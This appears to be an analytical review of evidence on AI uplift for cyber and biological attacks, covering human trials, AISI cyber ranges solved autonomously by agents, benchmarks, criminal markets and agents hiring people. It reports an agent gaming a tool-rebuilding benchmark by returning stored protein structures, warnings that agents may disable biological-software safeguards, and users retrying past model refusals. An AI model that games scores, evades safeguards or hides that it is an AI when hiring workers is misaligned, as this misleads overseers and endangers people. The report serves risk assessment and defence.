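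The best way to settle the matter is to repeat the trial with newer models. MATS's *Active Site*, a research fellowship page, mentions a new 2026 study of novices, but no results appear to be public yet. After seeing the first results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. That looks low in light of the later reanalysis. If the models' mistakes on paper were a large part of the problem, a bigger increase is plausible.

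Repeating the trial needn't be very expensive. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Finding people able to run a trial was a bigger obstacle than cost. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while the participants were still at work. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the faster screen-based tests correctly. That would be worth the money, because the two methods have led to very different assessments of the same generation of models.

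### RAND's cyber trial

A trial of computer intrusion had similar results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three multi-step practice attacks. Half of the participants had access to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

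Very few people completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the effects on completing a whole attack were not statistically significant.

Novices' 18-point gain is large enough to matter, so its lack of statistical significance leaves the result uncertain rather than reassuring. Splitting 157 people by both skill and access to AI leaves small groups. If each group had 40 people and AI truly raised novices' completion rate from 30% to 48%, the trial would find a significant difference less than half the time. The difference between novices' 18-point gain and the 5-point gain among more skilled people is also uncertain. It fits the idea that AI narrows the gap between the two groups, but RAND describes the evidence for this as limited.

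Novices who completed an attack did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. Random assignment made the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finished in each group may not be comparable. For example, if AI helped some slower people finish, their times would raise the AI group's average time and hide part of the benefit.

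Safeguards hindered participants more in this trial than in the Active Site trial, where the models had no safety classifiers. Models refused to answer half of the participants with AI at least once, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further attempts. The models might have helped more without the refusals, but it's hard to say how much more, because being able to keep asking doesn't guarantee a useful answer.

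### Help with starting and help with finishing

AI helped the novices in the cyber trial most with the first steps of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance throughout. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skill and the motivation to continue. The pattern was similar in the laboratory trial, where more of the AI group started each task and got some way into it.

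If AI helps more novices start a task, the number who finish may not rise in proportion. Suppose 60 of 100 novices start without AI and six of those 60, or one in ten, finish. With AI, 80 start. If the additional 20 are as capable as the rest, two of them will finish and the total will rise by a third. But people who couldn't have started without help may be less capable than those who could. If only one in 50 of them finishes, the total will hardly change, because nearly all of them will fail at a later step instead.

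That may partly explain why both trials found clearer signs of progress than of completion. Early help could still do harm, though. The organisers decide when a trial ends, but outside a trial, a person who gets past the first few steps may keep going for months or look for someone else to do the part they can't. Early success may also encourage people who would otherwise have given up or never tried, a danger Batalis and Sandbrink raised. RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers and to keep fixing known weaknesses in their systems.

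Help with early steps will also become more dangerous if later steps get easier. A model that gets many people to the bottleneck adds little danger while almost nobody can pass it, but if a newer model or a better tool removes the bottleneck, all of those people can continue. RAND sensibly recommends that researchers concentrate on measuring bottleneck tasks, though it would also be wise to keep counting how many people reach them.

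### Why the two fields may diverge

The two trials had similar results in 2025, but there are reasons to expect faster change in computing. Someone attacking a practice network usually finds out quickly whether a command has worked and can paste the exact error message into a chatbot. A novice in a laboratory may not notice a failed step for days, and then has to describe what went wrong without knowing which details matter. Repeating an experiment also uses up time and materials, while retrying a command takes almost none of either.

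A model can also replace the learner more easily in computing than in laboratory work. Nearly everything in the cyber trial took place on a screen, so a model could in principle have typed the commands itself. RAND tried this with newer models in 2026, and *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents solved every challenge in under an hour. A model working on the laboratory tasks would still have needed a robot or a person to do the physical work.

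## Tests of AI agents that do the work themselves

AI agents are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Someone who uses an agent to try to break into a network may learn nothing about networks, so testers measure the agent's performance rather than the person's skill. They record how much of the job the agent finishes, how reliably it works, what it costs and how much human help it needs.

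Like benchmark scores, these records don't measure uplift directly. An agent that can finish one of RAND's harder practice attacks gives a novice who can get it running nearly all the ability needed for that attack, but it may only save a professional intruder time.

An agent must be very reliable to finish a long task. If it gets each of 32 steps right 95% of the time and never retries, it will finish all 32 in only 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish in 72%. A small improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in completed attacks, and so can getting better at noticing and fixing mistakes.

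### Simulated network attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its first two ranges were "The Last Ones", which involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower", which involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

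No model finished either range until April 2026. That month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had also finished Cooling Tower.

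| Reported | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
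| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap as large as three versus six more than a third of the time.

The December results are much more decisive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it without human help in every completed run. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, even allowing for luck. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting.

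*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model cut both by more than 60%. The newer model costs about $11 an hour, far less than a skilled intruder. Some headlines, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), used the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical figures are a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

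AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to last much longer. The models also did things AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Besides applying known techniques, they formed hypotheses about the network, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools.

### How a simulated network differs from a defended one

Zero Energy's biggest omission was a security team to watch for intruders and respond to alarms, though its machines did have automated protection. The earlier ranges had even less protection, and AISI did not penalise the models for actions that would have set off alerts.

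An agent can retry without limit if nobody is watching, but a security team that notices one failure may shut it out for good. Retrying would then help much less, just as it would for an attacker who hires people who might report them. AISI's tests can't show how often a real security team would notice a failure.

Zero Energy was also easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than they should have had, so they started almost like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. AISI had also turned off one security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked software updates from September 2026 onwards. The next version will have separate tests that start outside and inside the network, which should show how much the mistake helped.

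The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old, forgotten systems. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network has fewer ways in but is also easier to navigate. A large company's neglected machines might give an agent an easier target than anything in Zero Energy.

Some evidence comes from real systems. In a defensive project, AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in a working computer system. For less than £150, one model found a five-step path by which an ordinary user could reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that the model found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems. GPT-5.6 Sol had missed them. But an agent looking for flaws with permission doesn't need to stay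 hidden. Real intrusions run largely by agents, which a later section covers, are better evidence of whether agents can avoid detection.

AISI calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human partner could improve it. That fairly describes what the models can do on such a range. But the test included no security team, so an attacker might achieve less against a company with an alert one.

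AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the figures probably overstate what an ordinary customer could get. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access.

### Time horizons

A cyber range tests a model on one network. To track progress across many tasks, METR measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours. It may finish them in minutes but still fail at some tasks that take people five minutes.

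In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year.

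AISI has a similar measure for hacking tasks but requires an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than that trend predicted. AISI limits how much computing each model may use, so its results are comparable but understate what an attacker with a larger budget could achieve.

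Time horizons and their trends are less precise than they look. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed people on just over a third of all its tasks, relying on experts' guesses for the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of progress, going from 5.3 to 66 hours would take more than a year.

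Despite the uncertainty, forecasters have been too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March that prediction already seemed much too low. METR's November figure is higher than the prediction, although it comes from a newer set of tasks.

These trends don't apply to every kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model through trial and error when a computer can check each answer. This is harder when success is vaguely defined or takes weeks to confirm, as it often does in a laboratory. The success of an intrusion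 is unusually easy to check, because the agent either gains the intended access or doesn't.

### Biological work on a computer

Much of modern biology is done on computers, where an agent does not need to handle physical materials. RAND tested whether seven agents could choose and operate specialised biological software, which normally requires knowledge of both biology and programming. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents could handle the first interactions with such tools, which could make the tools easier for non-experts to operate. Getting a program to run does not show that an agent can design something that works, and RAND recommends separate tests of design ability.

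Some developers publish a paper about their biological software but keep the program private, partly to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI and SecureBio, tested how much protection this gives. The team asked four coding agents to rebuild three published tools, one of them closed-source. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and either the paper or just its abstract, but no internet access. The team then scored each rebuilt tool on one main measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

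| Tool | Average score with the full paper, by agent | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-source tool that designs small molecules | 99% to 101% | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 77% to 110% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs protein structures | 0% to 23%, leaving out one agent that cheated | $31 |

The high scores are less impressive than they look. For the closed-source tool, the score was based on the share of molecules that were chemically valid, which doesn't show that any of them would be useful. The agents could also check their scores as they worked and focus on raising them, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the rebuilt tool was better overall.

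Some agents may have remembered ProteinMPNN rather than worked it out, since its program has been public for years. An automated check found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, but in only three of 24 for the closed-source tool. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result for that tool.

The most instructive failures came in attempts to rebuild RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% in most of its attempts, but it did so by returning a list of known protein structures instead of building a tool that could design new ones. Claude Opus 5 scored about 60% in its best two attempts, but almost none of its proteins contained beta sheets, a very common structural feature found in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. An expert would notice either problem, but someone who looked only at the score might accept the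 result.

The failures don't prove that agents can't do the work, because 12 hours on one processor may have been too little. RFdiffusion3's own published training program scored zero under the same limits.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that keeping a tool's program private isn't enough to control who can use its abilities. Their evidence supports this for selected functions of simpler tools. But the agents received the training data, which suggests that restricting sensitive data may protect a tool better than hiding its program.

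Agents seem weaker at deciding what to do than at doing it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to LAB-Bench, tested agents on 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. The agents saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next step. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41% of the criteria (95% interval 34% to 48%). Agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely picked the right next one.

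The scoring criteria are based on what each laboratory actually decided. Other choices might have been just as good, so the scores may be somewhat too low. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it unprompted, so a user who knows which hint to give could get much more from the same agent than a novice could.

BioBasicsBench, OpenAI's set of 100 routine laboratory tasks, tests a more basic skill, reading raw results. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI and the enzyme-design company Ligo drew the tasks from real experiments. Agents have to interpret microscope images, plates of bacterial colonies and instrument readings. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol but still has weaknesses. An agent without this skill would have to rely on a person to judge whether an experiment had worked,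 and a novice might get that wrong.

### Robots and hands

An agent that controls laboratory equipment could also replace some manual skill. In three laboratory checks, a liquid-handling robot followed scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high model and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Most novices in the Active Site trial failed to assemble DNA by hand. The tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that a robot can remove a manual step that stops many beginners. Someone must still own, load and maintain the robot.

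OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, which Turner quotes, describes a more ambitious test by Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the results. The work would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and it received no guidance after a run started.

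A simulation like this tests whether an agent can manage a long project. It is a much weaker test of physical work, because a simulator contains only the problems its designers thought of. In the Los Alamos pilot, ChatGPT told volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist. A simulator that describes every instrument correctly to the agent could not reveal that kind of mistake.

The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. A good result would therefore be weak evidence of what someone could do in a garage, but stronger evidence of what someone could do with access to an automated commercial laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum expects biological work to require less expertise as these "cloud laboratories", which customers operate remotely, become more automated and easier to access.

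The agent needs a person to do physical work that no available machine can do. It can instruct its user, who would then face the difficulties that novices had in the Active Site trial, or it can hire someone else, as the next section discusses.

### What the agent's user still needs

In late 2025 there was a good case that agents still needed skilled users. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* found that models were good at individual hacking tasks but relied on people to set objectives, coordinate the work and correct errors. The models struggled to keep to a plan, remember what they had learned about a network and recover from dead ends. Irregular warned against treating these limits as permanent, and a year later the Astra models overcame all three on Zero Energy.

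Setting a goal now seems to require little computing skill. AISI gave the models only an objective. That fits one of the criteria for "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. Under that criterion, a model can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target "given only a high level desired goal". AISI's objective was precise and achievable because experts had chosen it. A criminal would have to pick a worthwhile victim and decide what to steal, but many criminals can already do this, and those who can't could ask the model.

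Noticing errors is a more serious obstacle, especially outside computing. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight legitimate projects in which agents updated old scientific programs. The agents did much of the coding, and the researchers shifted to checking the results. Someone without scientific training can't do that checking. The fake version of RFdiffusion3 shows how badly an agent's apparent success can mislead such a user.

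A second agent could check the first agent's work. It would probably catch many ordinary mistakes, but two copies of the same model may miss the same errors. Models are also getting better at correcting themselves, though this is harder in biology than in computing because laboratory work gives slow feedback. Users will therefore probably need scientific judgement for longer than they need hacking skill.

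The third thing a user must supply is access, including access to a model. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, but for some tasks a downloadable one already works about as well. In the ProteinMPNN test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 averaged 92% with the full paper, and the hosted GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 91%. An attacker also needs a route into the target network, and AISI's tests supplied at least part of one. Agents may increasingly find that route too, since finding it is also a computer task.

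An agent can find a supplier or fill in an order form, but a supplier still has to provide the physical materials. The Frontier Model Forum warns that agents may ignore or disable safeguards built into individual biological programs, and it recommends controls outside those programs, including checks by companies that make DNA to order. Those companies can refuse a dangerous order from a person or an agent, provided their screening can detect dangerous sequences designed by AI.

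## Markets where attackers can buy skills

Computer criminals were buying skills from one another long before they had language models. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, trace how the trade developed. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled people built their own tools and broke into networks themselves. Later, some of them sold tools to others. The tools were hard to use, so customers also paid for help setting them up. Sellers eventually found it more profitable to bundle the tool and the help into a service, an arrangement known as crime as a service. Different groups now specialise in particular steps, such as breaking into a company's network and selling the access, or renting out networks of infected computers.

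AI could change this trade in three ways. Sellers could use it to cut their production costs, they could sell access to AI models, and AI agents could find and direct human workers.

### What attackers could already buy

Attackers who buy ransomware services need few skills of their own. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's latest assessment of internet crime, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. The most open programmes let almost anyone sign up. Customers may get the malicious software, help with negotiating the ransom, a website for publishing stolen data and a way to launder the money. The operators take a share of each ransom. One leading programme of 2025 let customers keep 80% to 85%, so someone who extorted $1 million would pay the operators $150,000 to $200,000.

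An AI model that wrote equally good ransomware would save this customer at most that fee, and only if it also replaced the negotiators and the money launderers. For much computer crime, it would be more realistic to compare AI with the internet plus the option of buying a finished service than with the ordinary internet alone. The uplift from AI would probably be smaller by that comparison.

Some services also depend on physical equipment, which a language model can't replace. In October 2025, police arrested seven Latvians accused of running a "SIM farm", a collection of devices that hold many SIM cards. It had at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards, and its customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts, many of them for fraud.

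Attackers who buy skills leave traces with other people. Europol contrasts the open programmes with closed ransomware groups, whose members have probably worked together for years. These groups write their own software, run much of their own infrastructure and buy little from others. Police find them harder to identify, partly because they appear less often in data that investigators seize or rivals leak. AI might therefore help some criminals in a way that a skills test would not measure. A group that uses a model to make what it used to buy may become much harder to catch, even if it is no more capable than before.

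### Cheaper production

Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of AI in an archive of underground forums. They collected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI-related terms between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. They read 3,203 of these closely and later added a sample running to 10 July 2026.

Coding assistants mostly saved time for people who could already program. Beginners got little from them because they couldn't tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next. Forum members who wanted criminal software still mostly used ready-made scripts, and the researchers found no serious malware for sale that contained a language model. AI had made more difference to high-volume businesses such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams, which were already highly automated and earned very little per attempt.

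In 2026 many more forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for general programming. But members reported falling prices for software work, and people who had finished AI-assisted projects complained that they couldn't make money from them. Hughes and colleagues describe AI coding as a new minimum standard rather than a gold rush. Falling prices help buyers, including any attacker who wants to hire a programmer. However, the only evidence that prices fell is forum members' complaints, and much of the work they were discussing was legal.

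Europol, which relies mainly on police investigations, describes more advanced uses. Fraud networks use AI to write scripts for call-centre staff and use voice chatbots to screen potential victims before a person takes over the call. These uses replace a lot of labour but little scarce skill.

Europol is less consistent about AI agents. It calls them "a developing driver for crime" in one chapter, but says in its outlook that criminals have "already begun" using agents that can run entire criminal operations. It gives no example. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal services, and no market for it. They argue that guides or products should have appeared on the forums by now if the method worked well.

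That is a reasonable inference about the low-level criminals who use these forums. It is much weaker for professional groups, which have little reason to discuss their methods there and may be more visible among the accounts that AI companies ban. The forum data also ends in July, before OpenAI released the Astra models that solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network, so a market could have appeared since then.

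### Models sold as criminal services

Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots built for crime. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground markets and forums. Only 25 advertised such services, offering 14 products in total. The sellers promised malicious code, fraudulent emails or scam websites. Lin and colleagues put the price of generating malicious code with these services at $5 to $199, compared with $399 from a traditional seller.

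The comparison assumes that buyers got what was advertised. Lin and colleagues paid for three of the products, including the best known, WormGPT, but never received access. Other WormGPT customers reported the same experience. The team estimated that WormGPT had taken more than $28,000 in two months. That shows demand, but if many customers also received nothing, some of the money came from cheating would-be criminals rather than from selling them a skill.

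The team obtained nine of the 14 products and found that not all were fake. Some could produce working malicious code that antivirus scanners missed. At least two of the nine ran on GPT-3.5, an ordinary commercial model from OpenAI, so OpenAI could cut off the sellers' access.

Forum members seem to have reached a similar conclusion about the specialised chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and much speculation, but no significant evidence that beginners had learned from these products or built working tools with them. Interest declined after early 2024. When one well-known product closed, people who said they were its developers called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Such admissions are usually more credible than adverts, but these sellers were also complaining about bad publicity and had a reason to make their product sound harmless.

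Europol still calls the dark web "an important hub" for malicious language models, citing an article by a security company. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forum study, since sellers can offer many products that few customers find useful. But Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major threat. Sellers' adverts and security companies' warnings are both poor evidence of how well a product works, and a warning based on adverts provides no further evidence.

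By 2026, access to a leading commercial model seemed to be the more attractive product. Forum members traded accounts and looked for cheap premium access, and a growing number of sellers took money for Claude access they never provided. Hughes and colleagues also found that tricks for getting around commercial models' safeguards had become harder to find and often stopped working within days. They take this as good evidence that safeguards hinder beginners.

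Prices in these markets could also help measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, for example, one seller charged customers for fake nude images of real women. Few people would pay for such images if any free image generator produced them on request, so a falling price could be a sign that safeguards are failing. The same idea might work for other criminal services, if someone checks that the sellers deliver what they advertise.

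### Agents that hire people

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents post jobs for people to do. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 public listings active on 20 February. By its own count, the site had 539,000 registered workers.

Of these listings, 99 (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job without anyone filling in a web form. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound, because software can also post through an ordinary web browser. That holds for posting by software, but the share posted by autonomous AI agents could be lower, because a person can use the same channels directly or approve each job that an agent drafts.

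The two researchers found further signs of automation. The typical gap between programmatic posts was four minutes, compared with 34 minutes for posts made through the website, and one account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Some posts reused the same template or told workers to send their results to an address on the poster's own computer. This is good evidence of automation, but a simple script with no AI could do all of these things, so the study can't show how many of the 99 jobs an agent chose to post.

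The researchers labelled the listings separately and agreed closely on which ones were relevant to security. They sorted the abusive ones into six classes:

| Type of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 |
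| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 | $4 |

The median price across all the listings, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker, and most of the abusive jobs were cheaper. The paper's summary incorrectly gives $25 as the median for all six.

"Abuse" is also too strong a word for some of these jobs. The largest class includes seven listings that asked workers to phone a public library, at least one of them to confirm its opening hours. It also includes a request to meet someone outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes what appears to be the same request as an example of people posting for fun. Someone could use the same method to check on a more sensitive target, as the researchers fear, but that possibility doesn't make these listings cases of abuse.

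The classes add up to 35 listings, while another part of the paper counts 51 abusive ones, so between 12% and 17% of the listings were abusive. Older studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary website for hiring people, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. People were therefore buying this kind of help online in large amounts more than a decade before agents could. The lower share on the new site doesn't show that it had less abuse, because the definitions differ.

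It isn't clear how much work the new site's users bought. The listings had room for 12,049 workers, and posters had filled only 1% to 2% of the places, judging by the paper's figures. But some workers may have done jobs without being hired. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid.

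Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that looked for things like requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, 51 of which the researchers had classed as abusive. But they tested the rules on the same listings they had labelled before writing them, and they reclassified two borderline cases as abusive after the rules flagged them. A fair test would use new listings, and posters would probably change their wording once they knew the rules. Still, many requests were so blatant that even crude screening should catch some of them, and the site appeared to have no screening at the time.

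For serious attacks, the most important limitation is the kind of work on offer. Nearly all the abusive jobs needed someone with a phone, an identity or the ability to go somewhere in person. The exceptions needed ordinary professional skills, such as those of a software engineer who would attend job interviews as someone else. None of the listings sought a virologist. The site might make it easier for an agent to get an errand done, but it is no evidence that agents can buy the scarce expertise whose absence stops most attacks.

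### Workers who don't know the purpose

Someone who takes a small job from an AI agent may not know what the job is for. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 listings described the poster as human, including every job posted through a programmatic channel, so workers also couldn't tell whether they were dealing with software.

Krook asks who would be responsible if such a job turned out to be part of a crime. The answer, based mostly on English law, starts with the "innocent agent", a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else. In an old case that Krook cites, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave some to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder but not the wife. Workers lose this protection if they know the essential facts of the crime, and may lose it if they suspect the truth and deliberately avoid asking.

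A person who deliberately uses an agent to arrange a crime is therefore in much the same legal position as the husband. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when an agent commits a crime its user never asked for. The user didn't intend it, the developer may not have foreseen it, the workers may not have known about it, and the law doesn't treat software as a person who can be guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap.

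Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios and finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party isn't liable. These numbers overstate the gap in liability, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario, and because only one person has to be guilty of a crime for someone to be held responsible. In deliberate attacks, the more likely problem is finding the user, who may have hidden their identity. Krook notes that police might then be tempted to pursue the workers, the only people anyone can identify.

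Among other reforms, Krook proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for commonly known risks, so they could be guilty without intending any harm. Applying this to workers could backfire, because a courier who realises afterwards that a delivery was suspicious is a valuable witness, but is less likely to call the police if the call could get them convicted. Mehta and Deshkumar's proposals seem better suited to preventing attacks. They want sites to label jobs posted by software, warn workers about risky kinds of work and require a person to approve the riskiest requests. These measures would give workers more reason to be suspicious without punishing them for reporting what they notice.

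### Hiring experts

An attacker stuck on a difficult scientific step needs someone with rare skills, such as a specialist contractor or a contract laboratory, which runs experiments for customers. An outsider might have supplied the expertise that Aum Shinrikyo lacked, but hiring one carries risks.

The sellers in a ransomware programme know that their customers are criminals, but a legitimate expert who discovers this may refuse the work or report it. Experts are also better than most people at recognising a suspicious request, and could lose their careers by ignoring one. An attacker can hire someone to run errands without explaining their purpose, but an expert usually needs some context to diagnose a failed experiment. The help an attacker most needs is therefore often the hardest to get without revealing something about the plan.

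Suppose, using invented numbers, that one expert in ten would agree to help an attacker and that a fifth of those who refused would report the request. Each approach would then have a 10% chance of success and an 18% chance of leading to a report. If a report ended the attempt, an attacker who kept asking would have about a 36% chance of hiring someone first (0.10 ÷ 0.28). That chance would fall to 18% if half of those who refused reported the request, or to 21% if half as many experts agreed to help at the original reporting rate. This example suggests that getting people to report suspicious requests can be as valuable as getting them to refuse.

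They also suggest a limit to what AI could add. An agent that contacted hundreds of experts would find a willing one sooner, but it would also reach someone who reports it sooner. The attacker's odds of finding help before being reported would improve only if AI made experts more likely to agree or less likely to report. AI might do this by helping an untrained buyer sound like an ordinary customer, which would weaken checks that depend on noticing a customer's ignorance, but not checks on who the customer is or what the order contains.

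There is very little evidence on whether any of this is happening. The forum study, Europol's assessment and the marketplace study don't examine contract laboratories or hired scientists, and neither the Active Site laboratory trial nor the screen-based study of novices tested this route. These studies therefore can't show whether AI has made it easier to hire experts for an attack.

Automation might eventually matter more than persuasion. Trained staff at a conventional laboratory handle customers' work and may notice that something is wrong. A highly automated laboratory could do the same work with fewer people seeing it, so a buyer might escape notice without being any more convincing. Such laboratories will need to check customers and orders more carefully to make up for the lost scrutiny.

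## What AI companies and security firms see attackers doing

Abuse reports describe what attackers have already tried, rather than what people and agents could do in trials and practice networks. A report usually begins when an AI company notices suspicious use of its model, through automatic filters, its own investigators or a tip from outside. Staff examine the account's activity and ban it from the service. They may also warn victims and the authorities, and they later publish some of the cases.

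An AI company can't investigate an account it never suspects, and it publishes only a fraction of what it finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones and says they "aren't typical misuse". Such cases can establish that a kind of misuse has happened, but they are little help in estimating how often it happens.

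AI companies and security firms probably detect careless attackers more often than careful ones. Anthropic points out, about biology, that a user who openly states a harmful purpose is often not very sophisticated, because a capable one can make the same work look legitimate. Among the cases they detect, companies tend to publish the most impressive. Nobody knows how far these two biases offset each other.

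### The 832 banned accounts

The largest published set of cases covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques. It includes only accounts with enough detail to make the match, so the 832 are a subset of the accounts banned in that period.

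About two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for "lateral movement", or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Most of the recorded activity was preparation for an attack.

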